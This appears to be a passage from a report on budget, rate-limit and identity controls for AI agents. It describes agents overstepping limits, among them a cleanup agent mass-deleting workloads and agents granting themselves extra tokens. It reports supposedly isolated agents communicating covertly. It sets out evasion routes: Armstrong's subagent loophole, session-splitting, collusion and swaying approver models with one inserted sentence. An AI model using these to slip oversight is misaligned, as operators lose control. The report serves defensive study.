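A budget limits how much an attacker can steal, but the attacker can still use up the budget and stop everyone else's work. Mohammadi tested a cap of 5% of the budget per agent against a group of 40 colluding agents. With the cap, the group moved $200,000 instead of $459,000. But twenty agents that each used their full 5% would still leave nothing for anyone else.

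Agents can also tie up a budget without spending it, by reserving units and never acting. Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire. This is safe if the agent hasn't yet sent its request, but once it has, an expiry can cause the extra payment in Zhu and Wang's example. Zhu and Wang's rule also lets attackers exhaust a budget if they can stop replies from arriving, because units can then stay charged indefinitely for payments that may never have happened.

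### Who counts as the same spender?

A cap of 5% per agent does little to limit an agent that can register under a new name and receive another 5%, so the software around the agents has to assign their identities. Muruaga's system ties each action to an identity that the infrastructure has verified, works out each sub-agent's permissions without asking any agent, and blocks the action if it can't establish who is acting.

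Muruaga tested the system against 24 attack variants from an adversary who knew how it worked, and it blocked 23. The remaining attack split the work across sessions. The system keeps separate records for each session, which Muruaga acknowledges is a limitation, so an agent could get around a limit by continuing in a new session.

Operators also can't assume that agents in separate environments act separately. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during the OpenAI incident that July.

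An operator may split work on purpose to pay less for insurance. Chen's answer is a theorem about common control. In Chen's example, one company controls several merchant accounts, and its agent wants to pay out $1,000 in refunds. Each running total has its own boundary, and inside a boundary the charge for refunds of e dollars is

Φ(e) = 0.5 × max(e − 100, 0)

The first $100 is free, so the company opens ten new sessions and refunds $100 in each. Its charge is $0. Under the common-control rule, the insurer first adds up the refunds from every boundary that the company controls and then charges

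Φ*(E) = 0.5 × E

where E is the combined total. The charge for $1,000 is now $500, whether the company uses one session, ten sessions or a separate agent for each refund. Chen proves that the same holds for any way of dividing a fixed total, because the formula uses only the sum.

Part of that $500 is unrelated to preventing evasion, because the combined formula also drops the free $100. A company that honestly paid the whole $1,000 in one session would be charged $500 instead of $450, and one that paid a single $100 refund would be charged $50 instead of nothing.

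The theorem also takes for granted the hardest part of the job. It assumes that the insurer can observe common control and that the company can't escape the total by relabelling actions, using proxy agents or trading with related companies. Inside one company, the infrastructure that assigns identities can establish this. Between separate firms, it is much harder:

- An insurer can demand ownership records and audits from its own customers, but it may know nothing about an affiliate that has a different insurer.
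- A payment company can see where money goes, though not always who controls the accounts.
- A regulator can demand records from everyone, but probably long after the agents have acted.

Chen analyses a related deception, in which a company lies about which model it uses, and finds that to deter this, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the same reasoning applies to hidden ownership, a company that saves $500 and has a 10% chance of being caught would have to face a penalty of at least $5,000. If the insurer has no chance of catching the company, no penalty is large enough.

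Common control also doesn't apply to firms that really are independent. Their agents may all respond to the same price alert, and the market as a whole could take on more risk than anyone had approved even if every firm stayed within its own budget. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove this risk, so they would reduce it in advance by limiting how much firms depend on any single model.

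### The sub-agent that an impact measure misses

Researchers found a theoretical version of this problem before companies were running many agents. Attainable utility preservation, one of the impact measures described earlier, compares each action with doing nothing and penalises only changes in the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent could therefore build a second agent and let it do the work.

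His simplest example, in a post called *Appendix*, has a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The robot gets its reward when any robot presses the button. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer penalises any change in how quickly the robot could reach a red button accessible only by teleporting.

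With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter. But if it has the parts to build another robot, it can do better:

1. It builds the second robot without moving closer to a teleporter or further away, so its own abilities don't change and it pays no penalty.
2. It then does nothing for the rest of the run, so there is no difference to penalise.
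3. The second robot walks to a teleporter, gains the power that the penalty was meant to prevent, and presses the blue button.

The second robot might help or hinder the first, and so change its abilities. Armstrong's solution in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is for the first robot to program the second to stay still for its first two turns. Switching it on then makes no difference to how fast the first robot could reach the red button. By the time the second robot moves, the first is doing nothing and incurs no penalty.

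The loophole is narrower when the program compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Armstrong found that, under this baseline, a sub-agent can still help an agent gain more power than the penalty was meant to allow, but can't help it lose more. He considers this worse for attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, which tries to keep states of the world within reach. He also points out that an agent doesn't need a sub-agent if it can restrict its own future actions. For instance, if it makes itself unable to turn towards the red button, it can walk past that button without any measured gain in power.

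One reader replied that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish a sub-agent from a person. The reader asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. People use complicated rules to decide such cases, and the reader expected that a robust impact measure would need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner, who had developed the measure, disagreed, arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. He had, however, called the loophole the main open challenge in impact measurement.

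Turner then proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal, because a useful sub-agent would have to increase that ability. Armstrong found that the agent could avoid this penalty too, by programming the sub-agent to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then leave the agent equally able to achieve its goal at every step, so building incurs no penalty.

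A budget of cost weights doesn't depend on what an agent could do, so an agent gains nothing by standing still. But the budget has the same gap if starting a sub-agent costs 1 unit and the sub-agent gets a fresh budget of 20. Making sub-agents share the parent's budget closes that gap for anything the program recognises as an agent. Armstrong doubts anyone can define a sub-agent in advance, and notes that even a boulder could serve as one if the agent set it rolling in the right direction.

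For the customer-service company, the equivalent of the boulder might be a script that the agent writes once and schedules to delete old records every night. The script makes no decisions and has no budget, and the agent may have finished its task before the script first runs. A program that charges only for the agent's tool calls would record one edited file. If the database charged for each deletion and traced it to the agent that scheduled the script, the deletions would count against that agent's budget.

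## Do limits on speed give people time to react?

People can stop a misbehaving agent only if they notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes serious. Osogami writes that people have often corrected their own mistakes in time, with rare exceptions such as the world wars, because they work slowly and on a limited scale, and that agents lack this protection. Operators use rate limits to restore some of it. The agent is still as likely to make a mistake, but it needs longer to repeat the mistake hundreds of times.

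Someone has to be able to step in while an agent is running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand, and that reviewers of finished work don't reliably catch agents' errors.

### How much can an agent do before someone stops it?

Suppose a rate limit gives an agent an allowance of A units. Each action subtracts its charge, and the allowance refills at r units an hour until it is back at A. If people need t hours to notice a problem, decide and stop the agent, the most it can spend in that time is

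A + r × t

The agent has at most A units when the trouble starts and receives at most r × t more, so it can spend at most A + r × t. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's speed, so it holds even for an agent that acts a thousand times a second. As with any budget, if some weights are too low, the harm can exceed the charges by a factor of up to the worst ratio of harm to charge.

An operator can also turn the formula around. If the company can tolerate a loss of D units, people have

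t = (D − A) / r

hours to respond. With A and r both at 20 and D at 50, they have an hour and a half. If the allowance is larger than the tolerable loss, no response is fast enough, because the agent can spend the whole allowance at once.

### 200 workloads in 90 seconds

Anthropic engineer Sachin Malhotra described an incident of this kind in a talk, *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). An agent was deleting computing jobs (workloads) that it had classed as unneeded. One step in its command produced nothing, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload instead of only the ones the agent had selected. In 90 seconds the agent deleted about 200 workloads, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training runs, possibly without saved progress. The agent was using Malhotra's credentials, which permitted everything it did.

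At that pace, an agent makes about 4,000 deletions in 30 minutes. With an illustrative allowance of 20 deletions that refills at 20 an hour, it can make 30 in the same time. The table shows the same comparison for other response times.

| Response time | Deletions at the incident's pace | Deletions with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 200 | 20 |
| 14 minutes | 1,900 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 4,000 | 30 |
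| 2 hours 48 minutes | 22,400 | 76 |
| 1 week | 1.3 million | 3,380 |

The middle column assumes that the agent doesn't run out of workloads to delete.

Most of these response times come from AI companies' own operations. The shortest after the incident itself is 14 minutes, the median time an AI system on Malhotra's team took to produce a first analysis of a software failure, according to AI Engineer's conference profile *Sachin Malhotra*. Someone still has to act on that analysis. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from public information that staff who receive an alert about an internal agent should dismiss it quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. They also cite Anthropic's statement that its reviews of agents' transcripts almost always happen within a week.

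OpenAI disclosed an incident in which it took 2 hours 48 minutes to stop an agent. Its monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. Letting the person on duty stop the agent before investigating could have saved far more.

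Software can respond faster than people. *AIR* (2026), a system that automatically detects and repairs agents' mistakes, typically took about as long to contain and repair an incident as the agent had taken to carry out the task. But it starts checking only when an action triggers one of its rules, so someone has to anticipate the type of mistake, whereas a rate limit of 20 deletions blocks the 21st whatever the reason for it.

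### The cap that followed

After the deletions, a neighbouring team built a program that checks requests before they reach the computing cluster. It caps the number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace (a separate section of the cluster). Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup agent after a few tens of workloads. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

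How well such a cap works depends on how the program groups the deletions it counts. If each of the 20 engineers had kept ten workloads in a separate namespace, a cap of 20 deletions per namespace would have let the agent delete all 200 workloads. The team could prevent this by also capping each agent's total deletions across all namespaces, or by allowing fewer deletions outside the agent's own namespace.

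If a limit of 20 deletions an hour resets on the hour, an agent can delete 20 workloads at 1:59 and another 20 at 2:00. An allowance that refills continuously would permit only 20 in that minute.

A cap can also shorten the response time if each refusal alerts someone. At the incident's pace, the agent would have reached a cap of 20 in nine seconds, and its next request could have paged the engineer on duty.

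### Harm that stays under the limit

The same allowance permits 14,420 deletions in a 30-day month. It would have let the cleanup agent delete the same 200 workloads in nine hours, for example overnight. An agent that makes 19 deletions an hour never triggers a refusal, so nobody gets an alert. The response time then depends on how soon someone notices the missing work, and slow losses are usually harder to notice than sudden ones. Lowering the refill rate can therefore lengthen the response time, which offsets some of the benefit of the lower rate.

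Mohammadi simulated attackers who spread a campaign over three periods to exploit a budget that refilled at the start of each. They got 72% of the campaign through. Mohammadi also tried adding a single limit for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the company's tolerance, and concluded that such a limit either causes an outage or has no effect.

Ordinary purchases typically use about 85% of each period's budget, or 2.55 budgets over three periods. A limit of 1.5 budgets across those three periods would stop honest work before the end of the second. A limit of 3 would never stop anything, because the three separate budgets already add up to 3. Only a limit between 2.55 and 3 could leave ordinary purchases alone and still restrain an attacker, and it would restrain the attacker only slightly. A longer-term limit is more useful for actions that honest work rarely needs, such as deleting backups.

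### Actions that need no speed

A rate limit doesn't prevent harm from a single permitted action, as in the PocketOS deletion. When actions have different weights, the allowance also works as a per-action cap, because an action with a weight of 30 never fits into an allowance of 20. The program has to refuse such an action or ask a person every time.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Another legal analysis, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), argues that these agents need confirmation prompts before high-impact actions and, where feasible, a way to undo what they have done. It proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the unapproved action, so that other work can continue. For example, a customer-service agent waiting for permission to delete a record could answer another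 customer's question.

An operator can also delay the effect of an action instead of slowing the agent, as Railway does with deletions. Anyone who notices before the delay ends can cancel all the deletions, whether there are 20 or 20,000. But a delay is unsuitable for an email that a customer needs now, and it can be dangerous when the action is supposed to prevent harm.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives an example from computer security of an action that shouldn't be delayed. If an agent had to wait for approval before isolating a machine that is leaking data, the leak would continue. The paper proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, with bounds, and let the agent take those at full speed. Actions in this class must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent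 can't take it.

### Can reviewers keep up?

The reaction-time bound assumes that people use the time they gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes mostly a formality, and a rate limit provides only the time.

A speed limit can also wear reviewers out. If an agent regularly needs 60 deletions an hour and has an allowance of 20, a reviewer will get requests for more all day. Most may well be harmless, but a reviewer who has approved fifty is likely to check the next one less carefully. Each approval also raises the number of deletions the agent can make. If an approval grants another 20, five approvals within half an hour raise the possible total from 30 to 130.

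Alerts can also arrive faster than people can read them. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's reported figure. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but agents whose alerts came late in the queue might keep running for days. An operator with many agents needs a way to pause all of them before anyone has reviewed the alerts.

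### Stopping once losses appear

A circuit breaker halts activity when measured losses reach a threshold, so it cannot act until losses are visible. Mohammadi tested one that stopped all the purchasing agents once observed losses reached the company's $250,000 tolerance.

| Control | Final loss relative to the tolerance | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 0.48 times | $120,000 |
| Circuit breaker, instant observation | 1.03 times | $258,000 |
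| Circuit breaker, 50-step lag | 2.2 times | $550,000 |
| Separate limits for each agent only | 2.4 times | $600,000 |

Even with instant observation, the circuit breaker overshoots slightly because the purchase that crosses the threshold has already gone through. The lag of 50 steps is as long as the rush to buy, so the circuit breaker stops the agents only after the rush has ended. During the rush, the agents make about 2.5 purchases per step and lose roughly $4,000 on each, so every step of delay adds about $10,000 to the loss.

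### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets had to deal with software that acted faster than people well before companies used AI agents. On 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets, jointly investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their staffs' report.

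An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. As a kind of rate limit, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-speed traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, and the program sold faster in response. It finished in 20 minutes. The firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using manual trading and several programs.

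An operator would make the same mistake by letting an agent's allowance grow with activity, for instance by permitting it to delete 5% of the workloads created in the past hour. A fault that created thousands of workloads would then also raise the limit on deletions. The refill rate needs to be fixed, or at least impossible for the agent and its surroundings to raise during an emergency.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, but buyers returned and some of the pressure to sell eased. The regulators' staffs took this as evidence that a pause can work, but it was a single event, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause.

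Other pauses that afternoon made trading more chaotic. Many firms' systems stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could assess the risk. Some firms switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and a significant number withdrew completely. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. A company whose agents all stop at once could face a similar problem if other work depends on them.

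Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Companies often can't undo what an agent has done, so a slightly late pause does them more harm than it does exchanges.

The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered that day. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Market-wide halts have had mixed results since then. US exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020 after the S&P 500 fell 7%. On three of those days the index closed down more than 7%, though that may only mean that the news was bad. China's market-wide circuit breaker closed the market early twice in four trading days in January 2016. China then dropped it because it seemed to encourage investors to sell before the next halt.

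### Knight Capital in 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had limits that its software didn't enforce. Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. An old version of the program counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight no longer used this version but had left it on its servers, and never retested it after moving the counting function elsewhere in 2005.

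On 1 August 2012, a setting meant for new software activated the old version on one of Knight's eight servers, which a technician had failed to update. The old program had no running total of its trades, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had some warning. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of this type. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

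The staff's response then made the damage worse. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old version on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Time to react would have been more useful to them if they had known to disconnect the system first.

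The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If it had enforced the limit and lost the same share of its positions, it would have lost about $140,000.

Knight had broken a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total, and to block erroneous orders that are too large, either individually or combined over a short period. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but hadn't considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

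The case is good evidence that relying on people to watch a screen is dangerous. It doesn't show how often automatic limits prevent losses, which is harder to learn because blocked orders seldom lead to public investigations.

### When does an agent need both a rate limit and a lifetime budget?

A lifetime budget, L, doesn't refill until a person renews it. An agent with both limits can spend at most the smaller of

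A + r × t and L

in any stretch of t hours.

A rate limit is enough by itself if people can repair the harm at least as fast as the allowance refills. For example, if staff can restore 20 deleted workloads an hour, an agent that deletes 20 an hour doesn't create a growing backlog. A lifetime budget is enough by itself if the company could tolerate the agent using all of it in a second. The customer-service agent's budget of two deletions per request is small enough for that.

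An agent needs both when its mistakes are lasting and its normal work adds up to more than the company could safely lose at once. Suppose the cleanup agent has good reason to delete 400 workloads a month, and a fault makes it delete them as fast as it did during the incident.

| Limits | Deletions in the first 30 minutes | Deletions in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit only | 30 | 14,420 |
| Lifetime budget of 400 only | 400 | 400 |
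| Both | 30 | 400 |

With only the lifetime budget, the agent would finish its 400 deletions in three minutes. With a rate limit as well, the rate limit constrains the agent for the first 19 hours, and the budget constrains it after that.

The total of 400 holds only if a person checks what the agent has done before renewing the budget. If the budget renews automatically every month, an attacker can spread a campaign over several months, as Mohammadi's did.

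## What happens when budgets meet real agents and real operators?

Experiments with current agents mostly use budgets of tokens or tool calls, which limit resource use but are a poor measure of harm. These experiments can still show whether agents behave differently when they know about a budget, and what they do after a program refuses an action. There is much less evidence from deployed agents, because few operators publish any.

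### Do agents respond to a token budget?

*Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments by Ramp, which sells spending controls to businesses. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 50,000 tokens to fix each bug, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. Its prompt showed how many tokens remained and warned that the task would fail if the agent exceeded its budget.

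In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their spending, success rate and number of turns barely changed. Lowering an agent's score as it used more tokens had no visible effect. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Next, when the agent reached the limit, it had to choose between stopping and giving itself more tokens. It chose more tokens 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. An agent told to finish a task has little reason to stop, but the 18-point drop when the wording changed suggests that many of these decisions depended little on the state of the work.

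In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of enforcing a budget from the effect of announcing it. Their agents repaired short faulty programs in up to ten attempts. Some runs had a cap, some had a sentence stating the budget, and some had an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which served as a placebo. The table shows the results for 136 tasks, each run four times, with a budget of 1,532 tokens.

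| What the prompt added | Cap enforced? | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| An irrelevant sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that knew the budget but had no cap used six times the stated amount on average. Enforcing the cap reduced token use by 94% and the success rate by 20 points. Announcing an enforced budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but an irrelevant sentence used as a placebo raised it by 7.2 points, so the content of the announcement was probably not what helped. Other wordings and a running countdown of the remaining tokens made no important difference.

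The test used two fairly small open models, and the agent could only submit another version of a program, which gave it few ways to economise. Still, the test supports Ramp's conclusion that something outside the agent has to enforce the limit, and Nabi and colleagues don't share Ramp's commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Can another model approve extra spending?

Ramp also tried having a separate model decide whether to allow more tokens. When the coding agent reached its limit, the approver received the task, the tokens used, the files changed and the commands run, but not the agent's opinion of its own work. It scored 1 for approving a run that later succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for any denial, so it should approve when it estimated the chance of success at above ½. The test set had 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens.

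According to the article's text, four of the six approver models approved in almost every case, but its table of results contradicts this. A model that always approved would be right about every promising run and wrong about every hopeless one. GPT-5.4 was right about 58% of the promising runs and 40% of the hopeless ones, so it approved 58% of the former and 60% of the latter. By the same calculation, all six models approved between 53% and 59% of runs overall. If the table is correct, the models struggled to tell promising runs from hopeless ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

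When the prompt stated each run's chance of success, all six models made the right decision every time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly found that models weigh the cost of actions well once they have explicit probabilities for what they can't observe. So the approvers could do the arithmetic but couldn't estimate the chance of success well on their own.

They also relied heavily on other people's estimates. The researchers added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was right in one version of the test and wrong in the other.

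| Approver | Correct decisions after good advice | Correct decisions after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 34% |

Warning the approvers that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. An attacker who could insert one sentence into the approver's prompt, or an agent that argued for its own request, could probably get extra budget from most of these models.

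Agents also forecast their own budget needs poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs by five leading models in four environments and prompted the same model at each turn to estimate how much more budget it would need. In every environment, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible after using 60% of the budget, and mostly predicted failure only in the last fifth.

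This is a problem for Sahoo's proposal that military agents present their planned calls and projected total before they start. The projections may often be too low, although planned tool calls are probably easier to forecast than tokens. Forecasts still have some use. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model predicted failure, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 points.

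### Agents that see the price of each action

A token budget doesn't include a price for each action. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a budget of cost weights by giving agents a price for each action and a total budget for each task. The prices were 18 units for a keyword search, 22 for reading a document, 70 for a broader web search, 260 for a deep-research tool and 520 for paging a person.

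In one test, GPT-5.4 faced 115 questions that it could answer only with deep research, which would have cost about 322 units in total. It never used the tool with a budget of 202, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644. Another 72 questions needed only a cheap search. The table shows what each of three models spent on those, on average.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
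|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three agents spent more when they had a larger budget, but the extra spending didn't go where it was useful. Gemini used deep research on 1.4% of these easy questions with the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% with the largest. Each model answered each question only once per budget, so small differences mean little. An operator who sets a generous safety budget to make room for unusual jobs should at least check whether agents start using it up on ordinary ones.

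The action costs in *EcoAgent-Bench* represent resources, and some of them are unsuitable for safety. Paging a person, for example, costs more than any other action on the list. Under a budget meant to limit harm, asking a person should cost little or nothing, because otherwise an agent could learn to save units by skipping the step its operator most wants it to take.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave open models $10,000 to spend on web searches while answering 500 questions, and varied the price of a search. At $50 per search, a model could afford 200. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they routinely went over budget even with the number of remaining searches in the prompt. When they had to work out that number themselves, none controlled its spending.

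The models also used searches on the wrong questions. To allocate them better, Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model needed help with a question. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, Google's Gemma scored 0.71 when the classifier allocated them and 0.67 when Gemma allocated them itself. The classifier was worse at predicting whether a search would help, because that depends on what the search returns.

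Google's Budget Tracker, which tells an agent how many tool calls it has left, gave more encouraging results. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that this information helps search agents, and describes a larger system built on it. In that system, the agent writes a checklist, plans its searches around the remaining budget and revises the plan as results arrive. When it proposes an answer, a checking step determines whether it should continue, change direction or start again. The run ends when any tool's budget is used up. In Ramp's test, by contrast, the agent saw a number but had no procedure for using it. Search agents may also benefit more from planning, because they decide at every step whether another search is worthwhile.

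There seems to be no published experiment in which agents can see the harm weights and choose a lower-weighted action that does as much damage. Chen leaves the study of agents that plan around known charges to future work.

### What agents do after a refusal

Chen tested three models on a live database, charging each action according to the loss it could cause. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out rows marked as stale. With a budget of 500 units, the program prevented a loss of $1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows in all 30 runs. Chen then counted how many more chargeable actions each model proposed after the program first refused one.

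| Model | Retiring the table | Clearing stale rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator couldn't give a model a single persistence rating. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the count combines identical retries, safer alternatives and attempts to get around the limit.

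Raising the budget to 6,500 units, just enough to cover deleting the table, removed the protection. Both GPT models then deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek deleted it in two and never proposed it in the other three. The budget of 500 had blocked the deletion, whatever the model was inclined to do, because it was smaller than the charge.

Agents sometimes seem to repeat blocked actions out of confusion. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a program that blocks tool calls when their requirements aren't met, found that one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. When the program explained what was missing, the model averaged 1.4 attempts. With explanations, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719, and agents later met the requirement and completed 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%.

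Explaining a refusal carries some risk when the rule is a budget. An agent that learns its $600 refund was 5 units over the limit may reasonably try $500 and then $100. Splitting the refund gains nothing if the charge is proportional to the amount, but if the charge depends on a threshold, the agent would learn from the explanation how to split it.

How much agents respect a refusal also varies with the model and the type of refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that withheld results for unanswerable questions. With this tool, three agents declined to answer 84% of these questions, up from 24%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The tool withheld evidence but didn't forbid anything, so this doesn't mean that the stronger models would ignore a ban.

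In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. The notice was only text, and their credentials still worked. Claude Code agents stopped even when their prompt claimed they had authorisation, because they gave the server's policy more weight. An explicit prohibition may therefore influence agents more than a shrinking budget, but nobody has compared the two directly.

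### Indifference, drift or evasion?

An agent may exceed or get around a budget for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What the agent does | Evidence so far | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Works as if there were no budget | Strong for token budgets | Enforce the budget outside the agent |
| Drift | Tries whatever still works, including actions with weights that are too low | Indirect | Correct the weights |
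| Evasion | Recognises the limit and deliberately defeats it | Isolated cases | Monitor agents and secure the accounting |

In the experiments by Ramp and by Nabi and colleagues, the agents were mostly indifferent to their budgets. Part of the reason is probably that an agent can't plan around a limit if it can't forecast its spending. The agents that never requested more budget weren't trying to game it either.

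Refusals can push an agent towards actions whose cost weights are too low, even if the agent never considers the budget. The program that enforces the budget may even run the search for actions that pass. In the system built by Pan and colleagues, when an action would exceed the budget, the program rejects it, returns to the previous state, rules that action out and has the agent produce another. If ten harmful alternatives each have an independent 10% chance of getting a score low enough to pass, and the program tries all ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%.

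Shang and colleagues found that when a scenario offered no safe way to finish, leading models most often proposed an alternative. Operators usually want this. Iyer and Babu set their weights so that a planner will take several low-risk steps to avoid a high-risk one. This tendency does harm only when an alternative's weight is too low, and no study seems to have measured how often that happens.

For deliberate evasion, the most relevant test is a scenario in *Instrumental Choices* (2026). An agent manages computing services that have run out of credits. It is 900 credits short and the services will slow down within six hours, but an official extension takes 72 hours. The agent could take credits from another team, but policy requires approval from the finance department. In one run, GPT-5.5 cut its own team's services to their documented minimum, which reduced the shortfall to 500 credits,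 and then left the task unfinished because it didn't have approval. The paper contrasts this with another run that handled the approval requirement differently, and warns that its examples don't show how common either decision is.

Agents sometimes get around controls, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated during the July 2026 incident. There is no comparable record of an agent deliberately exploiting cost weights, but this is weak reassurance because hardly anyone has tested for it and token budgets give agents little reason to try.

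### How an Anthropic team limits its agents

Malhotra's team at Anthropic maintains the systems that test new code and merge it into shared projects. After the cleanup agent's mass deletion, he proposed replacing yes-or-no permissions with four questions: how much an agent can do, how fast, what it can undo, and who will notice.

Some agent mistakes are harder to notice than others. Engineers sometimes tell the system to skip a faulty test. If an agent wrongly switches a skipped test back on, the test fails visibly and someone can skip it again. If the agent wrongly skips a good test, every check still passes and a bug may reach customers. The agent is therefore allowed to switch tests on, but only the engineer on duty can skip them. Both actions change one setting and are easy to reverse, so a weight based only on reversibility would be the same for both.

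The team uses what Malhotra calls the undo test to decide how much freedom to give an agent. If the agent can restore the previous state by itself and the damage from a mistake would be acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise someone else has to authorise it. For example, an agent may turn a new feature on for Anthropic's own staff, watch for bugs and turn it off again, but it can only propose releasing the feature to customers.

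Every action that changes something also draws on an allowance that refills over time, and this allowance is larger in the agent's own part of the system than in shared parts. For actions with low cost weights, the team adds tripwires, which alert a person when the total looks unusual but don't block anything. One agent opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. When the number of investigations per hour rose far above normal one morning, a tripwire alerted the engineer on duty. Each investigation was reasonable on its own, but most were redundant because dozens of the failures had the same cause. The team fixed this by telling the agent to look for a shared cause first.

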